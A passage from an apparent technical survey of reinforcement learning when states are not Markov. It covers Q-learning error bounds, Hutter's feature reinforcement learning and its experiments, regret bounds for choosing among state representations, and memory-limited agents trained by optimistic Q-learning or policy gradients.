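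### How far is the limit from the optimum?

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* bounds the gap by how much predictive information the state loses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and knowing the full history instead of just the state would change the probability of any event at the next observation by at most ε. The limit of Q-learning is then within

ε/(1 − γ)²

of the optimal Q-value of every history. The state misjudges the next reward by at most ε. Since values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), it misjudges the expected value of what follows by at most ε/(1 − γ). With the second error discounted by γ, the two add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) per step, and over the discounted future to ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, this is 100ε.

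Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, bounded how much reward the learned policy loses in POMDPs where the agent updates a finite summary step by step. Unlike the previous analysis, theirs does not assume that the process is already in its long-run regime. If the averaged MDP's errors in the expected reward and in the probabilities of the next summary are each at most ε, their bound works out to a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², again for rewards between 0 and 1.

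Hutter's theorem on approximately Q-uniform maps has the same formula, but ε is now the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of the same action across histories mapped to the same state, so the state doesn't have to predict anything well. Majeed and Hutter left open whether Q-learning has a guarantee for such maps. When long-run averages converge, Hutter's theorem and Kara and Yüksel's theorem together give one. Kara and Yüksel's theorem shows that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values of an averaged MDP. This is one of the surrogate MDPs in Hutter's theorem, with weights set by how the agent explored. Hutter's bound holds for all weights, so the learned policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

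Kara and Yüksel object to conditions that must hold after every history, because in a POMDP the guarantees about beliefs usually hold only on average. They analyse an agent that uses its last N observations and actions as its state. Their bound compares two observers who see the same N steps, one starting with the correct belief and the other with the long-run frequencies of the hidden states. If the expected distance between the observers' final beliefs is at most L, and costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most 2L/(1 − γ)². *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* (2026) gives an error bound for agents with finite memory when the disturbances depend on their own past, as they do in the machine example.

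A longer window makes L smaller when the observations are informative. However, the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length, and the convergence theorem requires each one to keep recurring.

Outside such special classes, there is no general bound. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that a soft version of Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, converges for a family of rules for updating the agent's state. It notes that bounding the remaining gap requires structure that non-Markov environments don't generally have.

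### Errors before the limit

These guarantees describe the limit, which an agent may take a long time to approach. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* also bounds the error after n steps by a sum of terms. The terms for the remaining influence of the initial estimates and for sampling noise also appear in an MDP. The additional term comes from the information that the state leaves out.

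This term averages to zero in the long run, but it can shrink slowly because successive errors are related. For example, during a long disturbance the machine's repairs keep failing, and each failure pushes the estimate in the same direction. The paper obtains a good bound on the term only by also assuming that the influence of past events fades quickly enough. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (2026) describes the same effect for a wider class of learning rules. With stationary non-Markov data, such a rule behaves as it would on data from a Markov process with the same one-step probabilities, apart from an error that vanishes over time.

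All of this assumes that the process is or becomes stationary. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* calls this a limitation and describes learning in non-stationary environments as a major open problem, except perhaps when the environment changes slowly.

### Estimates that share parameters

So far, the agent has kept a separate estimate for every state-action pair. When there are too many pairs, it can instead compute each estimate as a weighted sum of a few features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall, and learn only the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* extends the theory to this method, called *linear function approximation*.

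When the agent evaluates a fixed policy, the weights converge if long-run averages converge, the features are not redundant and the influence of the past fades quickly enough. In the limit, the estimates approximate the policy's values in the averaged MDP. Their root-mean-square error, weighted by how often each state occurs, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with any weights, or 10 times for γ = 0.9.

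Q-learning with shared weights can diverge even in an MDP. Suppose two states lead to each other with no reward, and the agent estimates their values as w and 2w. The correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9, an update in the first state has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so it increases a positive w by 0.8αw. An update in the second state has the target 0.9w, which is 1.1w below the estimate, and it decreases w by 2.2αw because the error is multiplied by the feature, 2. If the agent updates both states equally often, w goes to 0. If it updates the second state less than about 36% as often as the first, w grows without limit.

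An agent that evaluates the policy it is following visits states in the right proportions. Q-learning may not, because its target uses the best-looking next action, which the agent may rarely take while exploring. The paper identifies three special cases in which Q-learning does converge:

- The features represent the rewards and transitions of the averaged MDP exactly.
- The exploration policy is close enough to the policy that always takes the best-looking action. The closer γ is to 1, the stricter this condition becomes.
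- Each feature is 1 on one group of state-action pairs and 0 elsewhere. Q-learning then keeps one estimate per group, as it does with a feature map.

Even where the weights converge, the general bounds only compare the learned values with those of the averaged MDP. They don't limit how far the learned values can be from a policy's true value in the non-Markov environment. The paper bounds that difference only for POMDPs in which the agent uses a finite window of observations and actions, and this bound has an extra term for how slowly the effect of the initial belief fades.

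### The guarantees compared

In the table, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the tabular results also require every state-action pair to keep recurring.

| Result | Main assumption | What converges | Limit | Distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majeed and Hutter | Q-uniform map | Q-learning | Optimal Q-values | None |
| Kara and Yüksel | Long-run averages converge | Q-learning | Q-values of the averaged MDP | No general bound |
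| The same, with Hutter's theorem | Also, Q-values within a state differ by at most ε | Q-learning | Q-values of the averaged MDP | Policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² |
| *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* | Stationary process; state predicts the next observation to within ε | Q-learning | Q-values of the averaged MDP | Q-values off by at most ε/(1 − γ)² |
| Seyedsalehi and colleagues | Finite POMDP; summary predicts reward and next summary to within ε | Q-learning | Q-values of the averaged MDP | Policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² |
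| *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, fixed policy | Long-run averages converge; influence of the past fades quickly | Feature weights | Approximate values of that policy in the averaged MDP | Doesn't seek the optimum; error in the policy's true value bounded only for POMDPs with a finite window |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Q-learning | One of the three special cases | Feature weights | Approximate Q-values of the averaged MDP | Bounded only for POMDPs with a finite window and grouped observations |

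## Can an agent choose its own summary of the history?

The convergence theorems for Q-learning assume that the feature map is given. In 2009, Hutter proposed that the agent itself should choose the map, an approach he called *feature reinforcement learning*. The agent uses its own history to compute a score for each candidate map and searches for the map with the lowest score. This worked on small problems. Later theorems limit how much reward an agent loses while it chooses from a given list of maps, but producing a good list proved much harder.

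### What a feature map costs

The cost is a number of bits. Suppose someone wants to write down n symbols, drawn independently from m possible ones with unknown frequencies. A good code needs about n·H bits for the symbols, where H is the entropy of the frequencies: 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely symbols. It must also state the frequencies. With n samples one can estimate a frequency only to an accuracy of about 1/√n, so ½·log₂ n bits are enough for each, and the last follows from the others. The code length is therefore

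CL = n·H + ½ · (m − 1) · log₂ n

In a finite MDP, the states that follow action a in state s are independent draws from one distribution. The agent can apply the formula to each state-action pair separately and add up the results, which gives the bits needed to encode the state sequence, given the actions. It does the same with the rewards for each combination of state, action and next state. The cost of a map φ is

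Cost(φ) = CL(states, given actions) + CL(rewards, given states and actions) + CL(φ)

The last term is the length of a description of the map. It favours the simpler of two maps that agree on the history so far but differ on future histories. Hutter notes that the agent can leave this term out if all the candidates are fairly simple. The cost contains no term for the observations, so a robot with a camera doesn't have to predict every pixel.

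Without the term for rewards, the best map would put all histories in one state, because a sequence of identical states takes 0 bits to encode. If the term for states were missing instead, a map could use the latest reward, which is part of the history, as the state. The rewards would then follow from the states and take almost no bits to encode, although the agent could predict them no better than before. The term for states prevents this, because rewards that are hard to predict become states that are hard to predict, and those take many bits to encode.

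The formula fails for a map that gives each history its own state. It omits constants that are negligible only when states recur, so it assigns log₂ 1 = 0 bits to a state visited once. A more exact code that Hutter also describes would use about 10 bits for each of 1,000 new states, or 10,000 bits in total.

### The coin-flip example

Hutter illustrates the criterion with an environment in which each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and actions have no effect. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the latest one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate maps remember the last k flips. To keep the example small, Hutter encodes each reward given only the state the agent has just reached. His formulas give these costs after 1,000 steps:

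| Flips remembered | Number of states | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

With no memory, the agent sees four equally common rewards and needs 2 bits to encode each. If it remembers one flip, it knows whether the reward is odd or even and needs only 1 bit per reward. But the flip is unpredictable, so encoding the states takes another bit per step, which brings the total back to 2 bits. The agent must also store more frequencies, which makes the whole code 21 bits longer with one remembered flip than with none.

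When the state records the last two flips, it determines the reward. Encoding the states still takes only 1 bit per step, because each new state shares a flip with the one before. Remembering a third flip doesn't improve any prediction, and encoding the additional frequencies takes 183 bits. Hutter adds that in more realistic problems, some approximate map usually gives the shortest total code.

### Searching for a cheap map

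To search beyond a few fixed memory lengths, Hutter uses *suffix trees*, in which each state is a recent stretch of observations and the stretches can differ in length. For example, the states 0, 01, 011 and 111 cover all sufficiently long histories of 0s and 1s. If the latest observation is 0, the agent looks no further back, but after a 1 it looks at one or two more. The search changes the tree one step at a time:

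1. Pick a state at random.
2. With probability ½, split it by looking one observation further back, so that 01 becomes 001 and 101. Otherwise, merge it with the states that differ from it only in the oldest observation, if they are all in the tree.
3. If the change lowers the cost, keep it. If it raises the cost by c bits, keep it with probability 2⁻ᶜ.

The search sometimes accepts a worse map because it may need to go through one to reach a better one. In the coin-flip example, a search that starts with a single state can only split it into 0 and 1. After 1,000 steps, this split makes the map 21 bits worse, so the search accepts it about once in 2 million tries. The two splits that lead from there to the best map each save more than 460 bits. After only 30 steps, the first split would make the map about 8 bits worse, and the search would accept it about once in 300 tries. It therefore helps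 to start searching early, when the first split is more likely to be accepted.

### The full agent

Hutter combined the search with standard methods for MDPs. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. While it waits for the next observation, it tries changes to the map and switches to any new map with a lower cost.
2. It receives the observation and reward, and uses the map to find its current state.
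3. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards by counting.
4. It adds an exploration bonus, solves the Bellman equations and takes the best action.

The agent needs the bonus because it might otherwise act on wrong estimates and never correct them. In Hutter's example, treatment A cures the first patient, and the second patient dies after treatment B. An agent without a bonus would use A forever, even if the death was only bad luck.

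The bonus is an imaginary state with an extremely high reward that lasts forever. The agent pretends that every action in every state has led there once. After 9 real trials of an action, the estimated chance of reaching the imaginary state is 1/10, and after 99 it is 1/100. The agent therefore favors actions it has rarely tried, even if reaching them takes several steps.

In a finite MDP, this method provably limits the number of suboptimal actions to a polynomial. The proof assumes that the states are fixed, but here they change whenever the agent finds a better-scoring map. The bonus also makes untried actions attractive even when they lead into a trap, so it could lead a robot to go over a cliff.

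### Does the lowest cost identify the right map?

Sunehag and Hutter (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, proved that under certain conditions, after some finite time, the agent chooses only maps that predict as well as the best candidate. A map that predicts worse needs some fixed number of extra bits per step, while the penalty for additional states grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the coin-flip example, remembering one flip instead of two adds a bit per step, which soon outweighs the bits saved by encoding fewer frequencies.

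The theorem requires a finite list of maps, each using a bounded number of recent observations, and an ergodic source of the same kind. These conditions exclude the corridor of unlimited length.

The paper is mainly about predicting a sequence and has one short theorem for an agent that acts. That theorem uses a variant of the cost, also proposed by Hutter, which averages over possible state sequences and encodes only the rewards. He expected the original cost to penalise large state spaces too heavily. The theorem assumes that the agent's action frequencies settle down in each state, but doesn't cover which actions the agent should take. The variant may also ignore observations that improve predictions for only a few steps ahead, because these don't change the long-run number of bits per step. An agent that discounts future rewards may need those observations.

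### Experiments

*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) reports the first experiments on the approach. The agent took 5,000 random actions, searched for a map that fitted the resulting history, and then ran Q-learning on the map's states. The maps were suffix trees that included past actions as well as observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 677 such trees that use up to two steps of history, about 2 × 10¹¹ that use up to three, and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ that use up to four. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number by keeping only trees in which the current state, the action and the new observation determine the next state.

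They also ran ten searches at once, some of which accepted worse maps more readily than others, and let the searches exchange maps. In the cost function, they gave states a weight of 0.1 and rewards a weight of 0.9, and cut the penalty for storing frequencies to a tenth of its earlier value. With these weights, the costs in the coin-flip example are about 1,801, 1,003, 105 and 109 for zero, one, two and three flips. Two flips are still best, but one flip is now better than none, so the search can reach two flips without first accepting a worse map.

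They compared the agent with U-tree, an older algorithm that uses a local statistical test to decide which states to split; active-LZ, which is based on a compression method; and MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation to AIXI that averages over all suffix trees up to a chosen depth.

In one task, the agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid and its observations carry no information. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the bottom-right corner, and then starts again from a random cell. It has to use its own moves to work out where it might be. After 5,000 random steps, the agent found a tree with 34 states and an optimal policy. U-tree and MC-AIXI-CTW also found the optimal policy, but active-LZ had not found it after 50,000 steps.

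In another task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the door to the gold gives 10, and opening the other gives −100. After one listening result, opening the indicated door gives −6.5 on average, but after two matching results it gives +6.7, so the agent needs memory. The search found a tree with 39 states, and from 10,000 steps on the agent received as much reward as MC-AIXI-CTW. U-tree took up to 50,000 steps to reach a positive average reward.

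Nguyen and colleagues describe the learned policy as optimal. It listens twice, listens a third time if the results differ, and then follows the majority. Under the stated rewards, this policy is not optimal. A two-to-one majority is right only 85% of the time, so opening a door after one has an expected reward of −6.5. The policy earns about 0.33 per step, while an agent that keeps listening until the results favor one door by two earns about 1.08.

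In 2014, Hutter, Mayank Daswani and Peter Sunehag surveyed the follow-up work. One successor found the best suffix tree without a random search and scaled to Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The method needed so much memory that it had to discard its trees and start again from recent experience in each round of learning. Another successor used trees with loops, which can retain a cue indefinitely, and solved a maze similar to the corridor problem.

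Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, replaced the code length with a criterion based on values. For each map, the agent finds the Q-values that minimise

½ · Σ ( rₜ₊₁ + γ · max Q(φ(hₜ₊₁), a′) − Q(φ(hₜ), aₜ) )²

and adds a penalty for the map's complexity. The sum runs over all steps so far. The states no longer have to predict each other, only the values. On Pocman, the resulting agent was competitive with MC-AIXI in average reward, with less than half the computing time and 36 times less memory.

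Taken literally, the formula can give wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin flip leads to one of two situations, one with a final reward of 1 and the other with a final reward of 0. With no discounting, their true values are 1 and 0, but the values that minimise the squared error are 0.75 and 0.25, because moving them closer together reduces the error at the coin flip. The ranking is still correct here, but the values stay wrong however much data the agent has.

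The survey named Atari games as the next big challenge. In the Atari work, a planner with access to the game simulator played first, making deliberate mistakes so that the data would also show the results of bad moves. The learner then tried to predict the planner's returns from features of the game. In preliminary results, its predictions had good accuracy on the training data, but the survey gives no game scores and warns that such accuracy does not guarantee good play.

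### Choosing from a given list of maps

Other researchers left out the search and asked how much reward an agent loses when given a list of maps. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Maillard, Munos and Ryabko assume that at least one map on a finite list yields an MDP in which every state can be reached from every other. The other maps can be arbitrarily bad. The agent learns from a single stream of experience without restarts. They measure its regret against the best policy for the Markov map.

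The agent can't simply test which map is Markov. Such a test has to compare the Markov property with some definite alternative, and nothing is known about how the other maps behave. The algorithm judges each map by its rewards instead. It works in stages, each twice as long as the one before:

1. In a stage of τ steps, spend about τ^(2/3) steps exploring. Divide them equally among the maps, and run UCRL2 on each as if its states were Markov.
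2. For each map, compute a cautious estimate of the average reward it can deliver.
3. For the rest of the stage, use the map with the highest estimate. If its rewards fall short, switch to the next best.

The agent can use a wrong map without harm as long as it gets enough reward, and it never has to find out which map is right. The regret grows like T^(2/3). Over τ steps, the agent spends up to τ^(2/3) steps exploring and estimates average rewards to within about τ^(−1/3). An error of that size at every step adds about another τ^(2/3) to the regret. The bound also includes a constant that can be as large as 2ᴰ, where D is the diameter of the MDP, because the agent has to guess D.

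*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) reported regret of order √T, the best possible growth even when the agent knows the states. In 2018, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric pointed out a mistake in an earlier proof that the 2013 proof relied on. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, 2019) gave a new algorithm with a valid proof.

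Their algorithm is optimistic about maps as well as MDPs. It computes the highest average reward that each map could plausibly deliver and follows the most promising one. It drops a map if the rewards fall further below this promise than UCRL2's regret bound allows for a Markov map. If it has dropped every map, its guess for the diameter was too low, so it doubles the guess and starts again with the full list. For J maps with S states each, the regret is at most of the order

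D · S · √( J · A · T )

up to logarithmic terms, where A is the number of actions. For a single map, this is UCRL2's own bound. With twice as many maps, the agent needs twice as many steps for the same guaranteed average loss, which makes the guarantee useless for the 2 × 10¹¹ trees that look back up to three steps. The bound improves if all the maps merge states of one most detailed map, but it still contains the number of maps when the diameter is unknown. For those trees, running UCRL2 directly on the most detailed one, which has 64 states, would give a much better guarantee if its states are Markov. Ortner and colleagues didn't know whether the dependence on J could be merely logarithmic.

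All of these results require a Markov map on the list. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, 2014) covers lists that contain only approximations of one. If merged states differ by at most about ε in their rewards and transition probabilities, the merged model's optimal average reward is wrong by at most ε(D + 1), and in some MDPs it is wrong by more than εD/56. In one of the paper's examples, a difference of 0.05 in a transition probability changes the average reward from 0.5 to 0.545 when D = 20. Small errors in the probabilities matter more when it takes many steps to get from one state to another. An agent that follows the merged model's policy can lose a similar amount of reward at every step, however long it learns. The paper's regret bound for choosing among such maps relied on the same flawed argument as the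 2013 result. In 2019, Ortner and colleagues expected their new method to extend to this case but had not worked out the details.

### Where the programme stalled

In 2009, Hutter wrote that the most challenging task was to invent algorithms that propose good maps. The cost lets us compare two maps but doesn't show where to look for better ones. Suffix trees were convenient to search but too limited for many problems, and even their number grows very rapidly with depth. For larger problems, Hutter planned to describe each state by several features and learn which features influence which. The 2014 survey notes that finding the best such structure is NP-complete in general, and that doing so for every candidate map is too slow even with restrictions that make it easier. The regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the list of maps already includes a good one.

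The other obstacle is that the original cost favours states that are nearly Markov, which the agent does not always need. In Hutter's later example of extreme aggregation, four observations reduce to two non-Markov states without changing any value. After 1,000 steps, his 2009 formula gives a cost of about 780 bits for the four original states and 1,641 bits for the two merged ones. The agent would reject the smaller map because it predicts the next state and reward less well. The criterion of Daswani and colleagues does not require nearly Markov states, but the 2014 survey reports no guarantee for it. The regret bounds let an agent use a non-Markov map that earns enough reward, but they hold only if the list also includes a Markov map.

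It is unclear whether anyone has continued the programme in Hutter's form since 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, by Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, shares two authors with the 2019 regret bound, but it studies how to select features for value estimates when the environment is already an MDP. Research on regular decision processes is closer to Hutter's original question. The algorithm of Ronca and colleagues also builds its own states, but it again looks for Markov states. Many other researchers have stopped searching over discrete maps and instead train the agent's summary and policy together by gradient descent.

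## What can be guaranteed for an agent with a small memory?

Some researchers start from the agent's limits instead of searching for a good feature map. A working program has a fixed amount of memory and time per step, so it can't store its whole history and reread it before every action. These researchers fix the memory size, leave the environment unrestricted, and ask how much reward the agent is guaranteed to get.

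The agent keeps an *agent state*, a summary that it updates at each step from its last summary, its last action and the new observation:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The last four frames of a video game are an agent state, and so is the number of steps since the last reward, capped at 10. An update rule f assigns a state to every history, so it defines a feature map. But some feature maps have no update rule, such as the 75-state map for the coin flips that earn a reward when the numbers of heads and tails are equal. That map merges long leads, which the agent has to keep counting.

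### Q-learning with a growing horizon

Dong and colleagues analysed an agent whose designer supplies f and a reward between 0 and 1. It runs Q-learning with one estimate for each agent state and action, on a single stream of experience without restarts. It differs from ordinary Q-learning in two ways:

- **Optimism.** All estimates start at the highest possible value. Each update also adds an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
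- **A growing horizon.** The discount factor is 1 − 1/τ, where τ is the planning horizon. The horizon grows roughly like t^(1/5), so it is about 10 after 100,000 steps and about 100 after 10 billion.

The regret bound compares the agent with a reference policy π, which can be any policy, including one that uses the whole history. Let λ be the long-run average reward of π. After T steps, the agent's expected total reward falls short of λT by at most

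( 120·√(SA·log(2T²)) + 5m ) · T^(4/5) + 3Δ·T + ( 54·SA + 18·log T ) · T^(1/5) + 2m⁵

- S and A are the numbers of agent states and actions.
- m is the *averaging time* of π. From any history, the expected average reward of π over the next n steps is within m/n of λ.
- Δ is the *distortion*. It is the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of the same action after two histories with the same agent state, for any planning horizon of m or more.

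As T grows, every term except 3Δ·T becomes negligible per step, so the agent eventually loses at most 3Δ per step compared with π. It eventually loses at most 4Δ per step compared with the best policy of any kind, as long as the best policy based on the agent state has a finite averaging time. Dong and colleagues also show that in some environments every policy based on the agent state loses at least Δ.

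The bound doesn't contain the number of environment states or possible observations. An agent with ten states has the same guarantee in a small maze as on the Web if m and Δ are the same in both. A complex environment weakens the guarantee only if policies take longer to evaluate in it or histories with the same agent state differ more in value.

### Why the loss doesn't grow with the horizon

A simplified argument, which ignores noise and the bonus, shows where m and Δ come from:

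1. Merging histories can push each update off by Δ, and the error carries over from one estimate to the next. The estimates can therefore end up below the optimal Q-values by as much as Δ/(1 − γ), which is τΔ.
2. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate roughly equals the next reward plus γ times the estimate it acts on at the next step. Adding this up over many steps, the average reward is about 1 − γ times the average estimate, or the average estimate divided by τ.
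3. An error of τΔ in the estimates therefore costs only Δ per step.
4. The discounted value of π is within m of λτ. Dividing by τ again, judging π by its discounted value instead of its average reward costs at most m/τ per step.

A longer horizon reduces the m/τ loss but makes the estimates slower to learn. With a fixed horizon, the total loss from learning is about τ^(3/2)·√(SAT). If τ = T^(1/5), both total losses grow like T^(4/5).

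Hutter's bound for approximately Q-uniform maps allows a loss of 2ε/(1 − γ)² in discounted value. This is 2τε per step, so it grows with the horizon τ. Dong and colleagues show that some standard planning methods can lose reward at a rate that also grows with the horizon. Their agent avoids this because it keeps learning from the situations its own choices lead to. If its estimates for those situations are too high, the rewards it receives bring them down.

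### A numerical case

Suppose the agent has ten states and two actions, the reference policy has an averaging time of 10, and there is no distortion. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can't lose more than 1 per step, and the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. That takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 100,000 years at a million steps per second. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 per step takes about 6 × 10²³ steps. For an actual MDP with ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, UCRL2's bound falls below 1 per step after about 530 million steps.

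The time needed to match a policy grows with the fifth power of its averaging time, so doubling the averaging time can multiply the time needed by 32. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better agent could improve on T^(4/5) but conjecture that no agent can do better than T^(2/3). They say that regret bounds of this kind "tend to be very weak" and are more useful for general insight than for predicting performance.

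They tested the agent on their service station, where slow service damages the station's reputation, which the agent can't observe. The agent state records only whether a customer is present, so the agent learns a table of four numbers. Each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 and takes one step, while slow service is free and has an even chance of finishing at each step. Always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, the maximum, while always serving slowly earns about $0.09.

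Two simpler agents start with slow service and never settle on fast service. One estimates how often customers arrive and assumes this rate is fixed. The other tries fast service now and then, but this barely helps, because the reputation depends on the longest of the last dozen service times. The optimistic agent learns to earn more, but it does so at a reasonable speed only when its bonus and horizon follow schedules tuned for the example. With the schedules from the theorem, it takes a very long time to improve.

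### What the bound hides

An agent can do as well as its reference policy and still do badly. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* describes an endless row of cells, each with two actions, one of which is correct. The correct action earns +1 and moves the agent one cell forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The pattern of correct actions never repeats, and the agent sees only which of two colours its cell has.

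An agent that remembers its past actions knows where it is and earns +1 at every step, for a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9. The best fixed rule that chooses an action from the colour has a return of only about 4, because it earns +1, +1 and −1 repeatedly. An agent that uses the colour as its state could match this rule and still earn, on average, only a third of the possible reward per step.

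The theorem doesn't guarantee even that much. If we rescale the rewards to 0 and 1, the agent loses exactly 1 by taking a wrong action in any cell, because it can still earn 1 at every later step. Cells with the same colour but different correct actions therefore give a distortion of 1. The bound then allows a loss of 3 per step, which is more than the agent can lose. The distortion term is the same whether the reference policy is weak or strong.

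The averaging time also makes the guarantee weak in environments with traps. Suppose a robot can drive off a cliff and never earn any reward again. Averaging time is defined over every history, including those that end at the bottom of the cliff, where every policy averages 0. Any policy with a positive long-run average therefore has an infinite averaging time. The theorem still holds, but it only compares the robot with policies that earn nothing on average.

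### Summaries that predict enough

Distortion depends on optimal Q-values, which a learning agent doesn't know. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, instead use prediction errors, which an agent can estimate from data. They call a summary an *information state* if, for every action, it determines two things as well as the full history does:

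- the expected next reward
- the probabilities of the summary's own next value.

The belief in a POMDP has both properties, but some problems have a simpler information state. For example, suppose a machine wears out over time, and its owner can't see how worn it is without paying for an inspection. The machine's condition after the last inspection, together with the number of steps since then, is an information state. Unlike the belief, it doesn't require the owner to know how quickly the machine wears out.

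An *approximate information state* has these properties up to small errors. After every history, its predicted reward is off by at most ε and its predicted probabilities by at most δ, measured here as the sum of the absolute differences. An agent that computes the best policy from these predictions then loses at most

2 · (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best possible policy, from any history. Here ρ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent computes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound for γ = 0.9 is at most 20ε + 90δ. Errors of 0.01 in both predictions could therefore cost up to 1.1, when values range from 0 to 10.

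The proof follows the same steps as Hutter's for Markov states. Let d be the largest gap between the true optimal Q-values and those the agent computes from its summary. The two prediction errors add ε and γρδ to the γd in his argument, so d ≤ ε + γρδ + γd, and therefore d ≤ (ε + γρδ)/(1 − γ). The value of the agent's policy computed from the summary is also within d of its true value, so the policy loses at most 2d. This guarantee is stronger than the one for Q-uniform maps because the summary can be used to predict more. A Q-uniform map preserves optimal values but may give very inaccurate values for other policies, so Hutter's argument only limits the loss to 2d/(1 − γ).

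The theorem covers every history-based process, but it doesn't guarantee that a small summary with small errors exists. It also requires the errors to be small after every history, whereas training reduces only the average error over the histories the agent encounters.

### Training the memory with rewards alone

Kar and colleagues train the summary to increase reward rather than to predict anything. Their agent has a small number of possible memory values and two rules with adjustable parameters θ. The memory rule ν gives the probability of each new memory value, given the old value, the last action and the new observation. The action rule φ gives the probability of each action, given the memory value. Training adjusts θ to increase J(θ), the expected total reward of an episode.

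The agent needs to know how J changes with θ, which might seem to require a model of how the environment responds to each history. It doesn't, because of how the probability of an episode breaks down:

1. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's probabilities, from ν and φ, and the environment's probabilities, which may depend on the whole past.
2. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.
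3. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. Only the agent's own terms are left, and the agent knows those.
4. A choice at step t can't affect earlier rewards, so on average those contribute nothing to that step's term.

The result is the policy-gradient theorem for non-Markov processes:

∇J = expected value of Σ Rₜ · [ ∇log ν(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + ∇log φ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

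The sum runs over the steps of the episode, and Rₜ is the total reward from step t onward. The Markov property is never used because the environment's terms disappear at step 3 of the proof, whatever they depend on.

After each episode, the agent computes the sum from its own records and moves θ a little in that direction. When high rewards follow a step, this change makes both the memory update and the action at that step more likely in the same circumstances.

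These estimates are noisy because every choice gets credit for all later rewards, whether or not it helped produce them. In an MDP, an agent can reduce the noise by learning values alongside its policy. Here the values depend on the whole history, and Kar and colleagues leave an efficient way of estimating them to future work.

They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over K episodes, is at most of order 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. For episodes of 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for every combination of inputs and outputs, the bound is about 10⁶/√K. Guaranteeing an average below 0.01 would take about 10¹⁶ episodes.

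### When the gradient vanishes

A gradient near zero means that small changes to θ barely affect the reward, but the policy may still be bad. Consider the corridor where a light shows which door holds a reward of 1, and suppose the agent has two memory values, "left" and "right". Let p be the probability that it stores the light correctly and q the probability that it opens the door its memory indicates. Then

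J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The derivative of J is 2q − 1 with respect to p and 2p − 1 with respect to q. If p and q are both 0.5, both derivatives are zero, although the agent does no better than guessing. Storing the light and using the memory each help only when the agent also does the other. Random variation between episodes would eventually move the agent away from this point. If p and q both rise to 0.6, both derivatives become 0.2, so improving either rule increases J and also increases the benefit of improving the other.

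An agent can also get permanently stuck with a suboptimal policy. In Pendrith and McGarity's game, taking action 1 twice earns 2 and taking action 0 twice earns 1, while the mixed choices earn 0 or −2. Suppose an agent that can't remember its first choice starts with an 80% chance of taking action 0 at each choice. Following the gradient, it moves toward always taking action 0, where the gradient vanishes and it earns half the best reward. Kar and colleagues describe finding conditions that guarantee a globally optimal policy as an important open direction.

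### The five test environments

Kar and colleagues compared their method with two versions of an algorithm by Subramanian and colleagues. That algorithm trains a summary to predict rewards and observations while the policy learns from rewards. The two versions measure prediction errors differently.

| Environment | What the agent observes | What it doesn't observe | Memory values |
|---|---|---|---|
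| CheeseMaze | One of 7 symbols | Which of 11 places it is in | 8 |
| HallwayNavigation | Walls next to it | Its position on a 7-by-4 grid | 8 |
| HealthcareTreatment | The patient's health | Toxicity and resistance built up by earlier treatment | 3 |
| MachineRepair | Whether the machine is healthy or degraded | Accumulated wear | 8 |
| VelocityOnlyCartPole | Speeds of a cart and the pole it balances | Their positions | 4 |

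Each method had ten training runs per environment, each a million steps long. The reward-trained agent had the highest median score in all five environments and did especially well in CheeseMaze, MachineRepair and VelocityOnlyCartPole. The paper shows the margins only in plots.

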